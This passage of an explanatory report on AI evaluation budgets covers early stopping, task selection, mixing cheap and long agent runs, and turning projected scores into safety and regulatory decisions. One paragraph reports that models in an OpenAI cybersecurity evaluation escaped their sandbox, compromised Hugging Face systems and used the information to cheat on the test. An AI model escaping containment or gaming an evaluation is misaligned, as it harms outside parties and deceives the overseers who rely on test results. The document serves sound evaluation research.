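| Up to 50 million | 5 | 180 million | 230 million |
| Total | | 241.6 million | 298.6 million |

Resuming uses no more tokens than making ten long runs from the outset, while restarting uses 24% more. Resuming also lets the evaluator look at the results before starting the last stage, which takes three-quarters of the tokens and produces one success. If the budget covers only some of the unfinished runs, the evaluator should pick them at random, because picking the most promising ones would bias the estimate of how often long runs succeed.

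Resuming a run works only if the evaluator can save the conversation, the agent's files and the state of every machine the agent was using. That may be difficult for a simulated network of 20 computers. The evaluator also needs to tell agents about the large budget from the start, or they may plan for the small one.

### Stopping repeats once the estimate is precise

AISI's tool for ending repeats early, released in August 2026, is called optstop. As results arrive, the tool calculates a credible interval, which is a range that probably contains the true success rate. It does this for each task and for the benchmark as a whole, and stops testing under either of two rules:

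- **Precision:** the interval is narrow enough. By default, this means a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide.
- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped getting narrower, so more runs would add little.

A string of failures can narrow the interval before there have been enough attempts to see a rare success. So if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which means the actual width has to be below 1 point.

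*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, changing the scores by an average of 0.6 points and at most 2.2. It would have skipped 59% to 84% of runs with pass-or-fail scoring, and 93% to 97% with continuous scores, which carry more information per run.

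The benchmarks were MATH, GPQA Diamond (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and WritingBench (graded writing), none of which involves long agent tasks. Each answer costs little to generate, so Pilditch could plan about 2,000 runs per setting, many of which could be cut.

Optstop would probably save much less in an agent evaluation with 500 runs. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, narrowing a 97% interval to 5 points takes roughly 1,260 runs, so the evaluation would end before the precision rule applied and optstop would probably save nothing. With a target of 10 points, the evaluation would need about 310 runs, a saving of more than a third. Pilditch also expects smaller savings from evaluations with fewer tasks or repeats.

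The guard for rare successes had no effect in the nine settings because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the guard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the guard, it estimated 0.8% after 910 runs, which would cost $9,100 at $10 per run.

That simulation applied the guard whenever the estimate was below 10%, rather than the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it at the default, so an evaluator looking for rare successes should consider raising the threshold.

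AISI's *Early Stopping* also describes using Inspect to skip a task's remaining repeats after several identical results. On long agent tasks, skipping repeats after failures saves the most money because failures cost the most, but it can hide abilities. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an evaluator who stops whenever the first two runs fail has a 36% chance of seeing a success, compared with 67% from five runs. Skipping repeats after two successes saves less, but is safer for measuring which tasks an agent can solve at all.

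### Choosing fewer tasks

Evaluators can often drop most of the questions from static tests, in which a model answers each question once without tools. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work on HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, that reduced compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

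Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. A test with 14,000 questions can shrink to 100, but many agent benchmarks start with only 50 to 300 tasks. Each run's result also depends partly on luck, which matters more when there are few tasks to average over.

The figure for agents comes from Ndzomga, who kept only tasks that had been solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on that task. This is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.05 at 5%, so the first task is about five times as informative as the second.

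Across seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For agents with scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best selection method on each benchmark still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly on average. Predictions of the full benchmark score were much worse in that test, with an average R² of 0.65 even for the best methods.

The rule is therefore useful for comparing agents, but not for finding out what an agent can do with a large budget. It drops the hardest tasks, which nearly all earlier agents failed. Those failures add little information to a ranking, but the dropped tasks may include some that an agent can solve only in a long run.

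Ndzomga also needed results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark before the selection became reliable. A large jump in ability can make the selection outdated, and the evaluator would then have to run the full benchmark again on the models most likely to provide new information.

### Combining many cheap runs with a few long ones

An evaluator can keep every task by making cheap runs on all of them and long runs on a random sample. The cheap runs then show whether the sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest. Let $G$ be the score from a cheap run and $H$ the score from a long one. The combined estimate of the average long-run score is

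$$\hat\theta=\bar H_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\left(\bar G_{\text{all}}-\bar G_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where the bars mean averages and $\lambda$ is the slope of the line that best predicts $H$ from $G$.

Suppose short runs solve 30% of 100 tasks, and the evaluator makes long runs on 20 of them. The long runs solve 65% of this sample, but the short runs had solved 40% of it, so the sample was easier than the full set. With $\lambda=0.7$, the estimated success rate of long runs on all 100 tasks is $65+0.7\times(30-40)$, or 58%.

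The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between cheap and long scores. If $n$ of $N$ tasks have long runs, the correction multiplies the variance by

$$1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right).$$

If short-run and long-run scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the number of short runs is very large, using both reduces the variance to $1-0.64$, or 36%, of what the long runs alone would give. Getting the same precision from long runs alone would take 2.8 times as many of them. If a fifth of the tasks have long runs, the variance falls only to 49%.

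A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach when long runs succeed much more often than cheap ones. Suppose each task has one pass-or-fail run, which the evaluator pauses at the cheap cap and may later resume. Every cheap success then also counts as a long success. If the cheap score is $g$ and the long score is $h$, the correlation satisfies

$$\rho^2=\frac{g/(1-g)}{h/(1-h)}.$$

The table applies this formula to a long-run score of 60%.

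| Score of the cheap runs | Correlation | Variance remaining with many cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.27 | 93% |
| 0% | undefined | 100% |

In the last row, every cheap run fails, so $\bar G_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar G_{\text{sample}}$ are both zero. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is the average of the long runs. The evaluator has spent money on cheap runs and learned nothing about which tasks a long run would solve. Using the number of steps completed as the cheap score could help, but only if agents that complete more steps early on are also more likely to finish.

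Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide money between cheap and expensive ratings. If a cheap rating costs $c_g$ and an expensive one costs $c_h$, the best share of items to give the expensive rating is

$$\pi=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{\operatorname{Var}(H)-E}},$$

where $E$ is the average squared error from using the cheap rating to predict the expensive one. The formula applies only if $E$ is less than $c_h/(c_h+c_g)$ times the variance of $H$. Otherwise the cheap rating isn't worth its cost, and every item should get the expensive one.

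Suppose cheap runs cost $0.40 and long ones cost $10. With a correlation of 0.8, the best share of tasks to give long runs is 15%, which makes the variance 42% lower than spending the same money only on long runs. If the scores are 30% and 60%, as in the ten-run example, the best share is 32%, and the variance is only 9% lower.

Even that small gain requires adjusting the short-run score first. Predicting that every task that fails in the short run will also fail in the long run is wrong for 30% of all tasks, so $E$ is 0.30, which is more than the variance of 0.24. The evaluator should instead predict a 43% chance of long-run success after a short-run failure, which reduces $E$ to 0.17. The evaluator has to estimate that percentage from earlier models or from some initial long runs.

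Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on ratings of answers, not on agent runs, though they mention more and less reasoning by a model as a possible use. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. With settings from comparisons of other models, their method needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. When they had no such data, they learned the settings by giving the first 200 items the expensive rating. At $10 per run, that step would cost $2,000.

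Their method can also give some items a higher chance of being chosen, and it corrects for this by giving those items less weight. When long runs resume from short ones, the evaluator already knows the long-run result for any task a short run solved, and can sample only from the rest.

For example, suppose one cheap run on each of 100 tasks solves 30. The evaluator resumes 35 of the 70 unfinished runs, chosen at random, and 15 succeed. The estimated score is

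$$30\%+70\%\times\frac{15}{35}=60\%.$$

This costs roughly half as much as resuming all 70, and adds a standard error of about 4 points.

### Two ways to spend $5,000

An evaluator with 100 tasks and $5,000 could use an even plan or a two-stage plan. In the even plan, the evaluator runs every task five times, with each run capped at 50 million tokens and costing $10, AISI's average. In the two-stage plan, the evaluator first runs every task five times, with each run capped at 1 million tokens, and then spends the rest of the money on long runs of the unsolved tasks.

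To compare them, suppose that the tasks follow the ten-run example and the agent needs the same number of tokens each time it attempts a given task. Thirty tasks need less than 1 million tokens, ten need 3 million, ten need 7 million and ten need 30 million. The agent can't solve the other 40 within 50 million tokens. The even plan then uses about 12.1 billion tokens, which works out at $0.41 per million.

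| | Even plan | Two-stage plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap runs of all 100 tasks | none | $180 |
| Runs of the 30 easiest tasks at the full cap | $30 | none |
| Long runs of the 30 tasks needing 3 to 30 million tokens | $830 (five runs each) | $170 (one run each) |
| Long runs of the 40 hardest tasks | $4,140 (five runs each) | $4,650 (one run each) |
| Largest budget for one run of a hard task | 50 million tokens | about 280 million tokens |

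Dropping the 30 easiest tasks from the long runs saves almost nothing because the agent finishes them quickly. Even with the other savings, the two-stage plan allocates only about 12% more budget to the hardest tasks. It differs mainly in giving each of them one very long run instead of five shorter ones.

The even plan is better for measuring the average success rate at 50 million tokens and how reliably the agent does each task. It is also better for finding tasks the agent can solve within that budget but often fails. If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, five runs have an 83% chance of including a success, while a single longer run has a 30% chance unless the extra length helps.

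The two-stage plan is better for finding out whether the agent can do a task with a much larger budget. If a task always takes 100 million tokens, all five runs in the even plan fail, while the one long run in the two-stage plan succeeds. An evaluator worried about bad luck in a single run could instead make two runs of about 140 million tokens on each hard task.

Under the two-stage plan, one success in five short runs is enough to mark a task as solved. The evaluator should therefore report the result as the share of tasks solved at least once, not as an average success rate, and give the number and length of runs at each stage.

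The choice between these plans depends on the evaluator's purpose. Finding the lowest cost per success takes many runs of the same task. To test a forecast from cheap runs, such as the Bayesian fit to 20 capped runs, the evaluator should do the long runs on a random sample of tasks and keep their results out of the fit.

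## Using projected scores in safety decisions

AI developers decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, partly by testing whether it has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. If the model is below the threshold, the developer can use that result in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

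Safety cases often rely on two premises, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). One is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it didn't show in tests. The other is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself. A small token budget undermines both premises, because an agent that runs out of tokens may show neither the capability nor its precursors.

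### Why a threshold needs a budget

In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 20% success rate. If the score rises log-linearly between those budgets, the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million tokens would measure 17.5% and report that the model was below the threshold, while one who allowed 20 million would measure 23% and report that it was above. Both reports would be correct for the budgets tested, and the larger budget would cost about $2 more per run.

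*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do itself or enable a particular actor to do. Actors differ in how much they can spend, so a threshold needs to specify both an actor and a budget.

The same gap causes problems when a developer sells a high-compute mode of a model it has already tested. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, lets Google's Gemini 3 use more compute on each question. Such a mode doesn't need its own safety tests if the original tests covered its compute budget and its way of using that budget. If those tests stopped well short, the developer is releasing capabilities it hasn't measured, even if the underlying model is the same.

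McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators comparing models against a safety threshold use the same protocol and the same wide range of budgets for every model. Otherwise, a new model may look no more dangerous than its predecessor only because both ran out of tokens.

### Projecting to a state's budget

Noam Brown of OpenAI argued in June 2026 that a state could spend over $10 million on a single task. Testing every run at that level is impractical because five runs on each of the 107 tasks in Jorgensen and colleagues' evaluation would cost up to $5.35 billion with a $10 million budget per run. Brown therefore wants evaluators to test at small budgets, project the results to large ones, and state the uncertainty.

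In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against compute. Developers would then update their preparedness frameworks, which set out what safeguards different capabilities require, to account for realistic high-compute use.

A projection to $10 million extends six tenfold steps beyond the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs. At about 18 percentage points per step, the line in AISI's illustration would reach 100% at roughly $80,000 per run and an impossible 137% at $10 million. The real curve must flatten somewhere, so a forecast that far out depends mostly on what the evaluator assumes about the plateau.

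Brown makes an exception for a model's conduct over very long runs. An agent's willingness to break rules may not rise smoothly with budget, even if its success rate does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An evaluator who looked only at the number of tasks solved would have missed this behaviour.

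### What an attacker would choose to spend

Few attackers have a state's budget, but a large enough payoff can justify an expensive attack. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti therefore argued that evaluators should consider what an economically rational adversary would spend. Besides extending a single run, attackers can generate many variants of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack, and shift compute towards the most promising attempts. Cerruti considers fixed safety checks useful but insufficient for models that can make use of this effort.

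A simple calculation shows how the payoff affects the budget. Suppose success is worth $V$ dollars, and the probability of success $p(B)$ rises by $s$ with each tenfold increase in spending $B$. The attacker's expected profit is $V\,p(B)-B$, which is highest at

$$B^{*}=\frac{sV}{\ln 10}.$$

With the slope from AISI's illustration, $s$ is about 0.18, so the attacker would spend about 8% of what success is worth, or about $7,800 for a target worth $100,000. If the line continued that far, the attack would succeed 82% of the time, compared with 30% at $10. An evaluator who stopped at $10 because most users spend no more than that would miss most of the risk from this attacker.

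The attacker can also split the money across several runs, such as 25 runs of 2 million tokens instead of one run of 50 million. If each short run has an independent 5% chance of success against the same target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, compared with 30% for the long run. If the 5% is instead an average that comes entirely from a few easy targets, repeating short runs against the other targets gains nothing. The evaluator therefore needs results for each task, and should project performance at the attacker's total spending, not just at the length of one run.

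### Matching the test to the actor

McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while scores at low budgets indicate how accessible a capability is to everyone else. The budgets in this table are invented, but they show how the choice of actor changes the evaluator's task.

| Actor | Spending per task | Tenfold steps beyond a $10 run | How to estimate the score |
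|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10 | 0 | Test it directly |
| Criminal group | $10,000 | 3 | Test a few important tasks directly and project the rest |
| State | $10 million | 6 | Project it under several assumptions about the plateau |

Budget is only one of the ways an evaluation can match a threat actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns open-weight models, recommends matching the effort put into a test to the actor's technical skill. If an actor already knows how to do part of a task, the evaluator can give the model that knowledge as a hint, so that the model doesn't fail at a step where the actor wouldn't have needed its help.

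For actors backed by an organisation, the paper suggests tests that last several sessions and divide the work between participants. Tests in which people use the model can also understate the danger if they are too short, because participants may not reach full speed before the test ends, a problem that a larger token budget wouldn't fix.

The evaluator should also compare the model with the actor's other options. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human researchers, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours of expert work, more than 30 years of one person's time. A state that could already do the task for that money gains less from the model than an individual who can use it to do the task for $10. A high projected score at $10 million therefore isn't enough to show that releasing the model would make much difference.

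### The case for running the large budgets anyway

AISI says reliable estimates require long, expensive evaluations because some tasks are solved only late in a run. In its cyber tests, 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so a projection from runs capped at that budget would have had no successes on those tasks to work from.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that the token requirements for each task fall within a narrow range, which supports the same conclusion. But they also say that studying individual tasks reveals opportunities for prediction as well as limits, so forecasts may be possible for some tasks and not others.

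AISI is also working on its own forecasts. It now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It differs from Brown mainly on how much an evaluator should trust a forecast that nobody has checked with long runs.

Long runs are particularly useful when one success would settle the question. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives actionable help building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may be enough to justify restricting access, even if its frequency is unknown. A projected success rate of 3% at a large budget is weaker evidence than one such success, because the projection could be wrong about whether the model can do it at all. A few long runs that fail are not equally strong evidence that the model is safe.

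Short runs can still help an evaluator choose which tasks to run for longer. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of AI research agents' progress. Given the first 5% to 20% of a single run, no forecaster did better than assuming that the agent's best score would stay the same. Given several runs of each task, language models could partly rank the tasks by how much improvement remained, and their rankings got better with more runs. An evaluator could use such a ranking to pick tasks for long runs, and add a random sample of tasks so that the results still represent the whole test.

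### Weighing a missed danger against a needless delay

If a projection is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A projection that is too high may lead the developer to delay or restrict a model that would have been safe, and users lose the benefits in the meantime.

Let $M$ be the cost of missing a danger, $D$ the cost of a needless delay, and $q$ the probability that the model crosses the threshold at the chosen actor's budget. Releasing the model has an expected cost of $qM$, and delaying it has an expected cost of $(1-q)D$. Delay is therefore the better choice when

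$$q>\frac{D}{D+M}.$$

If missing a danger is 20 times as costly as a needless delay, the developer should delay when $q$ is above about 5%.

For example, suppose the actor would spend $100 per run, ten times the cost of the longest test runs. A log-linear projection from AISI's illustrative scores of 5% and 30% gives 48%. If each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the projection's standard error is about 5.6 points. With a threshold of 55%, the true score has about a 10% chance of being above the threshold, so the developer should delay even though the best estimate is below it. With a threshold of 60%, the chance is only about 1.5%, and the developer should release the model.

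A developer who saw only the central forecast of 48% would release in both cases. The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape, which could change $q$ considerably.

The developer can also pay for more tests before deciding. In the 55% example, a test that settled the question would be worth up to $0.9D$, because it would avoid a needless delay 90% of the time. If a needless delay costs $1 million, that is $900,000. A test of 535 long runs at up to $100 each would cost at most $53,500, so the developer should run it instead of relying on the projection. At $10 million per run, the same test would cost billions, and projection is the only practical option. AISI's approach therefore suits budgets that an evaluator can afford to test, and Brown's suits larger ones.

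The consequences of a wrong forecast depend on the actor and the capability. A successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster even if only one state could afford it. For minor fraud, the evaluator should worry more about whether the success rate at $10 makes the fraud profitable for thousands of people. Missing a danger does more harm when a model's weights are downloadable, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

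Assuming an unlimited budget isn't a safe default because it would make every model with a rising curve look dangerous, although some models barely benefit from more computing. For example, the model that kept reaching its limit on Cybench in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* may have been using its tokens unproductively. Adding the same allowance for extra computing to every model's score would have overstated this model's ability.

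### Legal thresholds based on training

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The threshold is $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) in the EU AI Act and $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for GovAI, Ord (2025) warns that large inference budgets could undermine these thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute.

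Few users could afford such an increase for everything they do, but an actor might need it for only a few important tasks, on which Ord suggests they could use 100,000 times the usual compute. This also changes the risk from stolen models. Stealing the weights saves less money for a thief who wants to run a commercial service, because they still have to pay for all the inference. But a thief who wants help obtaining chemical or biological weapons needs only a few good answers, and with enough inference, more of the models available to steal could provide them.

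Ruiloba Portilla estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap in Ord's example would take about 16,000 times as much, close to Ord's figure. However, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best performance still requires both training and inference compute. The ratio also varies by task, and larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks. Ord doesn't think regulators should necessarily abandon training thresholds, because the most capable models are still likely to be above them.

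Ord suggests that regulators could instead rely more on tests of what a model can do with a significant inference budget. SB 53 wouldn't allow this, but the EU AI Act would, since the EU's AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. Ord also reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for inference compute. To meet such a requirement, a developer still has to decide whose budget to consider.

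Another option is to set a lower training threshold for models trained further to use large inference budgets. Ord warns that this would blur the clear line that makes the current thresholds easy to apply.

### When expensive capabilities become cheap

Criminal groups may soon be able to afford a capability that only a state can afford today. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 million now would cost between $10,000 and $80,000 in three years.

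According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by less than the token count did. It fell by a factor of about three in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gave a much wider range for the annual fall in price, from 9-fold to 900-fold. Cottier argues that thorough evaluations may cost millions of dollars a year, but that without them governments and companies will have little warning of capabilities that soon become widely available. An expensive test can therefore be useful even if few attackers could currently match its budget.

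For a decision about one model, an evaluator should project how cheaply that model will run over its expected period of use, rather than apply these rates to its current cost per token. Much of the fall in Epoch AI's estimate comes from newer models that need fewer or cheaper tokens. Releasing today's model wouldn't make its own tokens 10 times cheaper every year, and withholding it wouldn't prevent the savings from newer models. The faster rate is more relevant to preparing for the capability, whichever model provides it.

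Epoch AI also warns that the fall may slow, because very small models may never be good general agents. Benchmark scores may also overstate the fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

### Less time for outside testers

Outside evaluators often can't run the tests they would choose. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Rising computing costs were making good security tests unaffordable, and testers often shared one connection to the model with others and quickly reached its usage limit.

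A usage limit can rule out long runs even for a tester with plenty of money. If a developer allows 2 million tokens per minute, the full 107-task evaluation could take more than nine days, while 20 runs per task at 1 million tokens each would take less than 18 hours. Some single runs, such as the MirrorCode run that lasted 19 days, are too slow for a short testing window at any price. A tester with a few days of access may therefore have to project high-budget scores from smaller runs.

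Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because testers depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. Testers may therefore find it hard to insist on a larger budget, or to publish a projection that makes a model look more dangerous than it did in the developer's own tests.

Testing earlier would give evaluators more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the most important time to test. If outside testers had access to earlier versions, they could measure the curve of score against budget in advance and use the last few days before release to check whether the final model still followed it.

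### What a report should state

AISI asks evaluators to disclose every limit they imposed, including tokens, turns, cost and time, so readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. Cerruti wants safety claims labelled with the level of adversarial effort they cover. *The Illusion of Evaluation* adds that the decision-maker should state the proposed action, the acceptable level of uncertainty, and the kinds of attack the test left out.

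The table shows what a report that uses a projection should state, with the $100 attacker as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Release without extra safeguards only if the chance of exceeding a 55% success rate is below 5% |
| Actor and budget | An attacker spending $100 on one run, or about 500 million tokens at current prices |
| Measured curve | 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, with the scores in between, the results for each task and the number of runs |
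| Largest budget tested | 50 million tokens, or about $10 per run |
| Method of projection | A log-linear fit chosen before the test, with its errors on earlier models' long runs |
| Projected score and error range | 48%, with a 95% range of 37% to 59% from sampling error alone, and separate results for curves that flatten sooner |
| Left out of the projection | Repeated attempts, better scaffolds, future price cuts and the model's conduct over longer runs |
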